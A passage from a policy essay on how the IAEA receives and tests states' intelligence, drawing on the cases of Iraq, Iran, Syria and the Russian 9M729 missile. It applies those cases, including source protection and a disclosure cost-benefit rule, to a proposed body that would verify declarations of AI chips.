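In the 10,000-chip example, the estimate of 19 per cent is so close to the threshold of 20 that the difference means little, because the inputs are invented. Poor calibration could easily move the estimate past the threshold, since statements to which Friedman's officials gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Another piece of independent evidence is especially useful when a decision is this close. Suppose the government can check electricity records, and the check detects half of all such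 clusters and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the check finds something, the chance rises to about 70 per cent and the government should ask for access. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11 per cent and the government can reasonably hold off. The check has to be quick, because the cluster may be training a model in the meantime.

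## How the IAEA receives and checks states' intelligence

The IAEA employs inspectors and laboratory analysts but no spies, so it often relies on member states for the first hint that a government has hidden something. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that national intelligence agencies and international inspectors complement each other. The agencies are better at detecting early signs of secret activity, while the inspectors can enter buildings to check because states accept them as legitimate. Arms-control agreements generally permit states to share intelligence with inspectors, though the practice remains controversial.

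### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991 the Agency mostly checked what states had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong. The declaration was correct but badly incomplete, because Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate isotopes.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere in Iraq, but they still needed intelligence to know which sites to visit. In June 1991, a team acting on American intelligence photographed lorries carrying calutrons away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

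According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), in 1991 the Agency set up a unit to analyse open sources and told its Board that it was using information states had collected by national means. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections. The Agency later asked states to report exports of nuclear material and equipment and, from 2005, suspicious purchasing enquiries.

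### From a tip to a question

"Third party information" is information that a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. Governments have tended to take their most sensitive material directly to the IAEA's leaders. In Vienna in 2005, for example, American officials showed them documents about Iran.

Such tips are a tiny part of what the Agency receives. As of 2014, states sent it about 700,000 nuclear accounting entries a year and about 2,100 declarations under additional protocols. They also sent around 150 reports of purchasing enquiries that suppliers had turned down, which can show what a secret programme lacks.

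The Agency's Department of Safeguards keeps this information on a computer network separate from the rest of the organisation, and locks classified papers in safes. Staff may see an item only if their duties require it, and they sign a promise of confidentiality that still binds them after they leave. These precautions haven't always been enough. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, note that the Agency found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential Agency documents, including questions inspectors were planning to ask. The Agency did not explain how Iran got them, so the leak may have come from a member government.

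For each state with a safeguards agreement, a state evaluation group compares all the information the Agency has. It checks a tip against the state's own declarations, inspection results, scientific papers, trade data and satellite images. The Agency bought satellite images from about 20 companies in 2014. Some radiotherapy machines are shielded with depleted uranium, so analysts can also check a state's uranium accounts against an international directory of radiotherapy centres. Specialists reviewing a scientific article consider whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical errors, and whether the work is relevant to safeguards.

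The group's report then goes through several internal reviews. The Director General takes the resulting findings to the Board.

If a tip seems worth pursuing, the IAEA always approaches the state concerned first. It may write to ask for an explanation, or send inspectors. If the state has an additional protocol, inspectors can also use "complementary access", a right to visit places beyond the declared nuclear facilities. The IAEA reports that most such concerns are resolved. It also acknowledges that some tips were not credible but doesn't say how many, so outsiders can't work out how reliable its sources have been.

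*The 2013 IAEA Director General’s Safeguards Implementation Report* (2014), a post on the lawyers' blog Arms Control Law, had criticized this secrecy two months earlier, objecting that the Agency had never explained how it authenticated intelligence or what expertise its staff had for doing so. The 2014 document answers only part of the complaint. It describes the reviews in some detail but has little on how analysts would tell a genuine foreign document from a good forgery.

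Some member states, including Russia, disliked the approach of judging a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Rockwood, in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, describes the 2013 reaction as "decidedly vitriolic" and writes that some states used the occasion to question existing safeguards measures.

### Iran's alleged weapons studies

The documents that American officials brought to Vienna in 2005 reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's nose cone that might have let it carry a nuclear warhead. The Agency called these projects the "alleged studies".

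Iran said that the documents were forgeries, but it did not dispute that some of the details were accurate. It said that those details concerned civilian or conventional military work. It also complained that it could not answer documents it had not been given. The Agency had some sympathy with this complaint. It had received much of the material only in electronic form, and the governments that supplied it had not given the Agency permission to hand over copies. The Agency told its Board that these restrictions, which limited Iran's ability to respond to the evidence, were making discussions with Iran harder.

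In November 2011 the Agency set out the case in a long annex to its regular report on Iran. It said more than ten member states had provided information, including purchasing and financial records and details of people's travel. It judged the material credible overall, partly because the separate pieces agreed on the technology, the people and the dates.

That is a reasonable test, but the number of states is weaker evidence than it seems, because readers of the annex could not rule out circular reporting. A purchase record from a foreign supplier that matched a name in a disputed document would be better evidence than a fourth government repeating what the document says.

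The Agency gave its final assessment in December 2015, after Iran and six world powers agreed a nuclear deal. It concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003 and continued some of the work afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter, though the assessment was mostly unfavourable to Iran.

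### The archive and the four sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages of nuclear records. Albright and colleagues write that the IAEA now has the whole archive. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named another warehouse, in Tehran's Turquzabad district, and urged the IAEA to inspect it. Inspectors went there in early 2019.

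The Agency came to investigate four sites. The table gives the account in Albright and colleagues.

| Site | What it was used for | When Iran cleaned it up | First access | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | headquarters of the weapons programme | 2003–04 | 2004 | none possible |
| Varamin | pilot plant for converting uranium | 2004 | 2020 | man-made uranium particles |
| Marivan | tests of high explosives | 2019–21 | 2020 | man-made uranium particles |
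| Turquzabad | store for equipment and material | 2018–19 | 2019 | man-made uranium particles |

"Man-made" here means that someone had processed the uranium, so it was not just part of the soil. Inspectors found these particles at Varamin some 16 years after Iran had cleared out the plant. Because the Agency had collected this evidence itself, it did not have to take Israel's word for it.

The Agency had weaker evidence for Lavisan-Shian. Albright's institute published satellite pictures of the demolished site in 2004, and the Agency used them to ask for access. By then Iran had removed the rubble and would not let inspectors examine it. The Agency nevertheless assesses that people there drilled a disc of uranium metal at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. It thinks the metal was part of about 10 kilograms that Iran had made at a laboratory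 in Tehran and never declared. Some uranium from that laboratory is still unaccounted for, which gives the allegation some support even without a sample from the site.

Analysts also tried to trace the equipment. They think Iran sorted the contents of the Varamin plant by level of contamination and packed them into shipping containers, some of which ended up at Turquzabad. Satellite images showed containers coming and going there between 2010 and 2018. The containers' current location is unknown.

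In May 2025 the Agency brought all this together in a 22-page assessment and concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes its finding that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. Marivan isn't on that list, presumably because the Agency could not establish that Iran had used nuclear material in the tests there. The Agency had already stopped treating its questions about Marivan and Lavisan-Shian as outstanding, though it said this did not mean they were resolved.

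The assessment was mostly about the past. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy*, Kelsey Davenport stresses that the Agency found no credible indications of a current undeclared programme of this kind, which matched the view of American intelligence. Davenport thought that a formal censure could derail the talks then under way between Iran and the United States. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to censure Iran and refer it to the UN Security Council. They also thought the Agency's assessment was too narrow, since the archive covers about 15 other major sites.

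On 12 June 2025, more than seven years after the theft of the archive, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board criticised Iran for cleaning up sites and for failing to explain the particles credibly. Diplomats quoted in Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* said that referring Iran to the Security Council would take a second resolution.

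### Forgery, missing evidence and sabotage

Iran had replied to the assessment within days, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that the main conclusions came entirely from documents supplied by Israel, an enemy that had sabotaged its facilities and assassinated its scientists. It called some of those documents forged and doubted that photographs from Marivan were authentic. It also said the only evidence that containers had moved from Varamin to Turquzabad was a single poor-quality satellite image.

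These objections may weaken the Agency's account of what happened at each site, but they don't explain the uranium. Iran does not deny that the particles were there, but says that saboteurs probably planted them and that its security services have found clues of this. Because of the samples, the argument shifted from whether the documents were genuine to how the uranium had reached the buildings.

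Sabotage is not an absurd suggestion, since Israeli agents had already emptied one warehouse in Tehran. But saboteurs would have had to contaminate Varamin as well as Turquzabad, and sabotage would not explain the movement of containers. Iran says that workers dismantled the containers on site, and that it has shown the Agency a film of how quickly this can be done. The Agency considered the evidence of sabotage insufficient. Some of the uranium at Turquzabad was enriched to as much as 18 per cent, and Iran says that neither it nor the Agency can explain this.

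Iran's complaint about procedure is stronger. Iran says that several claims appeared in the assessment before the Agency had raised them with it, including the claim that particles from Turquzabad matched material from the Tehran laboratory. Iran disputes a footnote on this point, which suggests that the Agency believes it had shared that result. If Iran is right, the Agency did not follow its own rule of asking first.

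Iran also argues that the Board closed these matters in 2015. The Arms Control Association finds this unconvincing because the Agency was now asking where the nuclear material had gone, a question Iran could have answered without confessing to a weapons programme.

Director General Rafael Grossi gave the Agency's side in a June 2025 statement to the Board (IAEA 2025, reproduced by Iran Watch). The statement begins with the particles and does not mention the archive. Grossi said Iran had repeatedly either failed to answer or given answers that were not technically credible. As a result, the Agency could not tell whether the missing material was still outside its control.

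### Inspections since the 2025 strikes

On the day of the Board's resolution, Iran told the Agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. As of November 2026, inspectors had still not seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the Agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that the bombing targeted.

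The Agency has also lost track of material it used to check. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The Agency should normally verify such material every month, but it has not done so since June 2025. On the first day of the bombing, according to the IAEA (2025), Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. The uranium may therefore be under the rubble, in a tunnel or somewhere else.

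An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 was meant to bring inspectors back, but Iran declared it void in November after another critical Board resolution. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the Agency stopped all its inspections in Iran. It resumed work at the Bushehr power plant around the start of June. Grossi told the Board that month that Iran had not engaged with the questions in the 2025 assessment (IAEA, 2026). In September he said Iran had provided no information about the state of its declared material or facilities during the latest reporting period (Anadolu Agency, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'daki nükleer tesislerin durumu hakkında bilgi sahibi olmadıklarını söyledi*).

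At the Board's November meeting, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) quotes them as saying there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

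Iran has also told the Agency that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while President Trump is threatening more attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) adds that Iran complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the Agency to keep what it knows confidential. A reward may well produce useful tips, but it may also make the accused state more reluctant to let inspectors in if it suspects that what they see will help its enemies choose targets.

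### Al-Kibar, the reactor inspectors never saw

In Syria, the Agency received intelligence too late to inspect the building it described. Israel bombed the building, at Al-Kibar in the eastern desert, on 6 September 2007. Israel and the United States had known for months that it was probably a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. The United States did not brief the Agency until 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the bombing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, criticised the delay and the use of force before inspectors could establish the facts.

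By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained man-made uranium particles. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, which the Agency thought unlikely. Syria refused to allow another visit or give access to three other places that might have been connected with the reactor.

Inspectors spent three years trying to work out what the demolished building had been. In May 2011 the Agency concluded that it had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the following month and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. If the Agency had learned of the building in the summer of 2007, before it was demolished, inspectors could have asked to see a nearly finished reactor and asked where its fuel would come from. The Board could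 have learned something from a refusal too.

Israel had reasons to keep quiet. Syria could have stalled, as North Korea had in 1993, and once the reactor was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material. But because Israel kept quiet, Syria never had to answer the allegation while the reactor was still standing.

Western governments handled Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow differently. Their intelligence agencies had found the plant while it was still secret. The governments withheld the information for some time, but they revealed it in September 2009, before the plant was operating and while inspectors could still examine it. According to Albright and colleagues, the disclosure forced Iran to put the plant under safeguards. Inspectors arrived within weeks.

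Even after the 2011 finding, the Agency concluded for 2013 that Syria's *declared* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use (quoted in Arms Control Law). Because Syria had no additional protocol, this conclusion did not rule out an undeclared reactor, though it could sound as if it did. A similar conclusion about a country's declared chips would also be easy to misread.

Progress on the case resumed after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In 2025, about 18 years after the bombing, the Agency reported finding man-made uranium particles at one of the three related sites.

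### What a body for AI chips could copy

Much of the IAEA's procedure isn't specific to uranium, so a body that verifies chip declarations could also form a team for each country, keep tips on a separate network, and check them against declarations, trade records and satellite images. It could ask governments to report export licences they had refused and orders that suppliers had found suspicious. The IAEA also compares one state's report of exporting nuclear material with the other state's report of receiving it. The same check on chips might have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, if both countries kept honest records. A chip body should also publish how many of its tips proved right, which the IAEA doesn't do.

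Asking the state first would be riskier for a body checking chip declarations than it is for the IAEA. Albright and colleagues think the Agency's request to visit Marivan in 2019 prompted Iran to hurriedly demolish buildings there. The demolition left some uranium behind, but a similar warning could lead a state to remove all the evidence of undeclared chips.

A chip body's main disadvantage would be the lack of a test like the swipe samples. Suppose there is an even chance that a tip about a secret uranium store is true. If samples would reveal man-made uranium at 70 per cent of real stores and 1 per cent of innocent warehouses, a positive result raises the chance to about 99 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to 23 per cent. Now suppose the tip is about chips and the owner has had three months' warning. If 80 per cent of guilty owners would have emptied the building by then, finding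 no chips lowers the chance only from 50 to 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but swipe samples would still be more informative than a search for chips under most plausible ones.

The closest substitute is probably the kind of accounting that supported the claims about Lavisan-Shian. For chips, this could mean checking serial numbers in a smuggler's ledger against sales records and the register. But the IAEA took the samples in Iran itself, whereas the sales records for Nvidia chips would come from an American company and the ledger might well come from American intelligence. China could reasonably object that the two were not independent.

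## Protecting sources when making an accusation

If American officials gave a verifying body a copy of a smuggler's ledger, the smuggler might learn that somebody had copied it. He would then work out who had access to it, warn his customers and keep his accounts somewhere else. Sharing almost any secret evidence of an undeclared cluster carries a similar risk, so governments often keep it to themselves.

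### How an accused state finds the source

The accused state's security service will start looking for the source by asking who could have known the details in the accusation. Suppose an accusation says that a warehouse holds 2,000 AI chips, which arrived on 3 March and are in the north hall. If 400 people know that the building is full of computers but only 12 know the date and the hall, the full accusation leaves 12 suspects, while one that mentioned only the computers would leave 400. The service could also tell each of the 12 a slightly different number of chips and see which number appears in the next accusation.

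*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, examines how this risk affects what governments disclose. It calls information "sensitive" if others could respond to it in ways that harm whoever released it, and calls that harm an "adaptation cost". A government that recognises its own phone calls in a transcript will change how it communicates. An exposed informant may go to prison or be killed. A published aerial photograph shows the target which places are under observation. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

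During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. This helped to unite other countries against the Soviet Union, but it also gave the Soviets information they could use to evade American intelligence. In an earlier draft of the book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson quote a complaint in a CIA memo from March 1963 that, after so many revelations, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". That month, the agency's director circulated a damage assessment which concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. Publishing the photographs still looks like the right decision, given what was at stake.

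When an accusation concerns hidden chips, the risk to the source depends on how the agency learned of them. A technician who reports on a small cluster is in the most danger, because if only ten people know about it, the security service has at most ten suspects. Agencies also rely most on human sources for these small clusters.

An accusation based on a tracked shipment shows the buyer that somebody tampered with the crate. By comparing the accusation with the delivery route, the buyer may be able to work out which warehouse the agents entered and who let them in. If an accusation reveals that an agency has intercepted a broker's messages, the broker and his customers will change phones, and the agency could lose track of ten other deliveries. Press reports that American agencies had put Megaspeed's former head under surveillance gave everyone who had dealt with her a reason to change phones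 too.

An agency that has broken into the software that manages a data centre's computers may have the best evidence, such as a current list of chips with their serial numbers. Once the owner learns of the break-in, it can fix the security flaw, or leave it open and feed the agency false numbers. Other data centres that use the same software can fix the flaw too.

The owner can also move the chips. At eight chips per server, 2,000 chips make 250 servers, which would fit on about ten lorries with each server on its own pallet. Syria could clear away the ruins of its reactor at Al-Kibar, but it could not have moved a working reactor to another town and restarted it. A chip owner would have to leave the cooling equipment and power supply behind, but could claim that they had served ordinary computers.

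An accusation may prompt an owner to move undeclared chips, so an agency can start watching the building before anyone makes one. If ten lorries leave the night after the accusation, that is new evidence, because an innocent owner would have little reason to send them, and the lorries might lead the agency to the new site.

### Ways to disclose

A government that decides to use its evidence can choose how much to reveal. It reveals the least by giving the verifying body a tip that contains only an address. If the body can visit the address or check it against its own records, it may find evidence that it can publish without mentioning the tip. The tip is of little use if the body can do neither.

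A government can also give its conclusion but remove everything about how it knows, which intelligence officers call "scrubbing". The American official's claim about DeepSeek's chips in Inner Mongolia was scrubbed. Carnegie and Carson argue that scrubbing often removes the details an investigator needs to check the claim, and that it makes the claim harder to believe, since the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome.

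The same doubt can arise when a state withholds companies' secrets. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' costs because competitors could use them. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a violation. Rivals would face the same uncertainty if a state refused to hand over its chip factories' production records.

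In a private showing, intelligence officers let a few officials at the verifying body examine the evidence but not keep it. The officials can ask questions and look for signs of forgery, but everyone else has to trust their judgement.

Allies with their own intelligence services can also compare the evidence with what they already have. But an accuser often has to convince governments it does not trust. For example, Carnegie and Carson suggest that the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

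Publication lets everyone examine the evidence, including the accused.

An agency may be able to avoid most of this exposure by finding the same fact in open material. Once it knows the warehouse's address, it can buy commercial satellite images or look through company filings, and publish those instead. A satellite search of a whole country would probably miss a cluster of 2,000 chips, but analysts who already knew the address might notice new chillers on the roof. The accused state could still wonder why anybody had picked that warehouse out of thousands. The open evidence also usually proves less, since chillers don't show what is inside the building.

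### The 9M729 missile

The United States revealed its evidence in stages during a dispute with Russia over a cruise missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and Russia took over the Soviet obligations. In July 2014 the US State Department publicly reported that Russia had broken the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile. The department did not name the missile or say where it was tested. Russia denied the charge and complained that it had seen no proof.

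American officials said they had told Russia much more in private, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of companies that made the missile. In late 2017 they publicly named the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729. A year later Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly disguised the tests. He said Russia had first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for some missiles not meant for use on land. It had then fired the missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, so each kind of test could look legal on its own.

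NATO's foreign ministers declared in December 2018 that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The next month, Russia showed foreign military officers a launcher and a missile canister and said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. Nobody could verify that range by looking at the canister. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Later disclosures probably harmed the United States less than the first would have. Russia already had the test coordinates, so its security service would have learned little from a published description of the tests. But the delay in publishing also did harm, because by the American account Russia went from testing the missile to deploying it while most of the evidence was still secret.

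The allies' support made the accusation somewhat more credible, since several NATO members have capable intelligence services and European governments had good reason to want the treaty to survive. But the public could not tell how many allies had their own evidence and how many had accepted an American briefing. Their support did not change Russia's behaviour. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no international body could examine the evidence and give a ruling. A chip agreement with such a body would at least give an accuser somewhere to take its evidence before publishing it.

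### When disclosure is worth the risk

A government can compare these choices with a simple rule. Let G be the amount by which a disclosure raises the chance of a successful challenge, and V the value of success. Let L be the added chance of losing the source, and W what the source would be worth in future. Disclosure is worthwhile when

G × V > L × W.

Suppose that exposing a hidden cluster is worth 100 points and that there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will expose it even without any disclosure. The table gives the net value, G × V − L × W, of four kinds of disclosure for three sources: an informant who is about to leave the job (worth 10 points), a technician who will stay for years (40), and secret access to software that many data centres use (300). All the numbers are invented.

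| Disclosure | Chance of success | Chance of losing source | Departing informant | Long-term technician | Software access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare tip | 15% | 2% | 4.8 | 4.2 | −1 |
| Scrubbed summary | 25% | 10% | 14 | 11 | −15 |
| Private showing | 50% | 25% | 37.5 | 30 | −35 |
| Publication | 60% | 90% | 41 | 14 | −220 |

The government should publish the departing informant's evidence, show the technician's evidence privately, and say nothing about what it learned through the software.

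For the technician, publication also passes the test, with a net value of 14, but it is still worse than a private showing because it adds 10 points of expected benefit and 26 points of expected loss. A government should therefore apply the rule to each further step as well as to disclosure as a whole.

An accuser may lose little by revealing even an excellent source. Carnegie and Carson point out that the loss is small if the target already knows about the collection method, is about to discover it, or can't afford to adapt. For example, the target might realise that satellites were watching a cluster but have no money to build another one underground.

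The rule works less well when the source is a person. A technician matters for more than their future reports, and a government that recruited them has a duty to protect them. It might get the technician and their family out of the country before making the accusation. It would then certainly lose the source, but it would avoid risking someone's life.

Under the rule, the decision also depends on how well the verifying body can keep a secret. A private showing has a 25 per cent chance of exposing the software access. If better security cut that chance to 5 per cent, the net value would rise from −35 to 25, and the government should share the evidence.

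### Whether secrecy brings in more intelligence

In a draft chapter, Carnegie and Carson developed that last point into a theory of international organisations. They argue that for sensitive information, an organisation should work more like a bank vault, receiving the evidence and limiting who can see it. Its own experts would then test the evidence, and the organisation would publish their conclusions without the details that would expose a source. Earlier scholars had mostly argued that international organisations help states cooperate by spreading information.

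One theory is that protecting sources matters only when a government faces a "disclosure dilemma", where it would gain from incriminating another state but would suffer if everyone saw the evidence. A government with evidence against itself or a friend has no such dilemma, since it can keep quiet. If this is right, better protection will bring in more intelligence, mainly about rivals, and states will break the rules less often because they are more likely to be caught.

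Before the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, the United States sometimes kept important evidence to itself. In 1978 it found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicising the evidence would help other countries act together against the programme, but they decided not to.

The United States helped set up and pay for the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but at first withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. The tribunal later adopted procedures to protect confidential evidence, including more closed hearings. According to Carnegie and Carson, the United States then shared intelligence that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

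Carnegie and Carson (2019) also tested the theory on nuclear weapons in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysing all cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the IAEA strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their book repeats this approach for trade and investment disputes, comparing what happened before and after an organisation changed its rules. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, adds that its data cover how 106 organisations handle sensitive information.

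It is hard to be sure that better protection caused the increase in sharing. The IAEA made its reforms in the early 1990s, soon after the Cold War ended and inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme. Either event could have made governments more willing to share intelligence even if the IAEA had changed nothing. Carnegie and Carson discuss the end of the Cold War as an alternative explanation in the book, but they write in their draft chapter that it also made the reforms politically possible, so the two causes are hard to separate. The IAEA also became more willing to use intelligence at about the same time, so governments may have shared more partly because they expected the Agency to act on it.

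The effects of protection are also hard to measure. Any count of secret disclosures leaves out those that stayed secret. If protection improved, outsiders would probably hear about a smaller share of disclosures, so the true increase could be larger than the recorded one. A fall in the number of suspected facilities could mean that states built fewer or that they hid them better. The evidence that protection encourages sharing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents violations, particularly since the tribunal case also suggests that protection encourages sharing.

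Few organisations can promise complete secrecy. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of its computer systems. The official still thought the protection was useful because it kept everyone else out. This would not reassure an informant in China, because the Chinese government is among the most likely to get in.

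Even when sources are well protected, each government can still choose which violations to tell the organisation about. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state does, and *Briefly Noted* says this is partly why Iran receives more scrutiny than Pakistan, an American ally. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA has far fewer rights there. Still, a chip body that depended on American tips would probably learn much more about hidden clusters in China than about those in countries friendly to the United States.

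Secrecy can also make an organisation's own members suspicious. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) wrote that specialists had been quietly redesigning the IAEA's safeguards for a decade without explaining the changes to member states. Acton concludes that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the organisation and the agency that supplies it, though he thinks verification needs more sharing.

### Staying silent to protect the rules

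A government may also keep a violation secret when no source is in danger. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising a violation can encourage other states to break the same rule. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and would do little harm to their reputations. A state that feels directly threatened by the violation may also copy it in self-defence.

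They set this out in a mathematical model with three states. One state breaks a rule, and only the second, the enforcer, sees it. The enforcer can reveal the violation or hide it. If it reveals the violation, the violator chooses between returning to compliance and accepting punishment, and the third state then decides whether to break the rule too. Revealing the violation is the better choice if the enforcer can punish the violator severely enough to make it stop. Otherwise, revealing it may only lead the third state to break the rule as well.

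Declassified documents show that American leaders reasoned in much this way about nuclear weapons. They concealed another state's progress when they thought it was irreversible and would lead others to follow. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other governments and organise punishment. But Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment can undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

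The same reasoning could apply to chips. If the United States learned that a small country had 5,000 undeclared chips but could not make it give them up, revealing this might lead its neighbours to hide chips too. The model's assumption that the enforcer would rather tolerate one violation than see two might not hold for a large Chinese cluster. American leaders might prefer to build a hidden cluster of their own, which would give them less reason to protect China's secret. Either way, other states should not take a lack of public accusations as evidence that every register is complete.

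### Article X of the draft AI treaty

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers how states share intelligence with the Coalition Technical Body and provides for protecting confidential information. But anything the technical body passes to its Executive Council reaches both the United States and China, the Council's first two members.

Suppose the warehouse with 2,000 chips is in China and the United States reports it. If the technical body passes on everything it receives, the Chinese government will see the report at once and can start looking for the technician. Even if the body withholds the details, both countries must agree to an inspection, so the government would have to learn the address before inspectors could set out. The owner could then remove the chips before they arrived, since this would take only enough time to load ten lorries.

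American officials would probably respond by telling the technical body as little as possible. The draft partly allows for this, since it supports the two governments' own efforts to check on each other. The United States could keep the technician's report to itself, watch the warehouse, and, when ready to ask for an inspection, give the body only the address.

Other countries would have a harder choice. Suppose a Japanese agency had recruited the technician. Japan would not initially sit on the Council, so it could not vote for an inspection, and reporting the warehouse to the technical body might expose its source to China. It might prefer to tell the Americans privately, and the technical body would then get the report late or not at all. A whistleblower who contacted the body directly would risk the same exposure without an agency's help.

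The drafters could reduce the danger by adding a small vetting unit whose staff came from neither the United States nor China and whose files neither government could open. The unit could write a full report for a few authorised staff and a version without the sensitive details for everyone else, a method that Carnegie and Carson describe. The treaty could also let the unit withhold an address from the accused state until inspectors were nearby. But both countries would then have to admit inspectors based on evidence they had not seen, and each would suspect the other of having supplied it.

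## Iraq 2003 and the credibility of later accusations

Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States and Britain published far more intelligence than governments usually do to argue that Iraq had given the UN an incomplete account of its weapons. The account did have gaps, but the weapons Iraq was accused of hiding no longer existed. Journalists, voters and officials have cited this mistake in later disputes about intelligence, and a government that accuses another of hiding AI chips should expect them to cite it again.

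### A declaration of 12,000 pages

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, so that inspectors could check the list and see everything on it destroyed. Iraq lied about much of this, and did not admit to a biological weapons programme until 1995. But in 1991 it had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in 2002 and 2003 after leaving the IAEA, described this history in evidence to Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010). The secret destruction broke the Council's rules and made it hard for Iraq to prove later that the weapons were gone.

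Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002, when American forces were already gathering for a possible invasion. The Security Council gave Iraq a month to make a new declaration that was accurate and complete. On 7 December Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, many of them reprinted from earlier documents. UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council* (2002) reports that the inspectors found little new evidence in it about weapons programmes.

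Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, said on 19 December that the omissions put Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, a phrase many people took as a step towards war. In January the American ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, gave two examples, which VOA quotes. Inspectors had found 12 chemical warheads at a storage depot and 3,000 pages of documents in a scientist's home, and the declaration mentioned neither. Both omissions were real, but the warheads were empty, and Blix said the documents revealed nothing new.

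Blix did not consider the declaration a material breach, because the inspectors had never claimed that Iraq still had weapons. He had hoped that Iraq would use it to hand over any weapons it had left and blame some general. He was disappointed, but told the inquiry that he had perhaps been unfair, since Iraq could hardly declare weapons it did not have. He also thought the Americans would have accepted only a declaration that listed weapons, in which case a true one could not have satisfied them.

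### "Unaccounted for"

The inspectors used a method called material balance. For each kind of weapon, they started with the amount Iraq had made or imported and subtracted what it could show it had used or destroyed. The remainder was "unaccounted for":

unaccounted for = produced − *proven* use − *proven* destruction

What Iraq still had was a different quantity:

still held = produced − *actual* use − *actual* destruction

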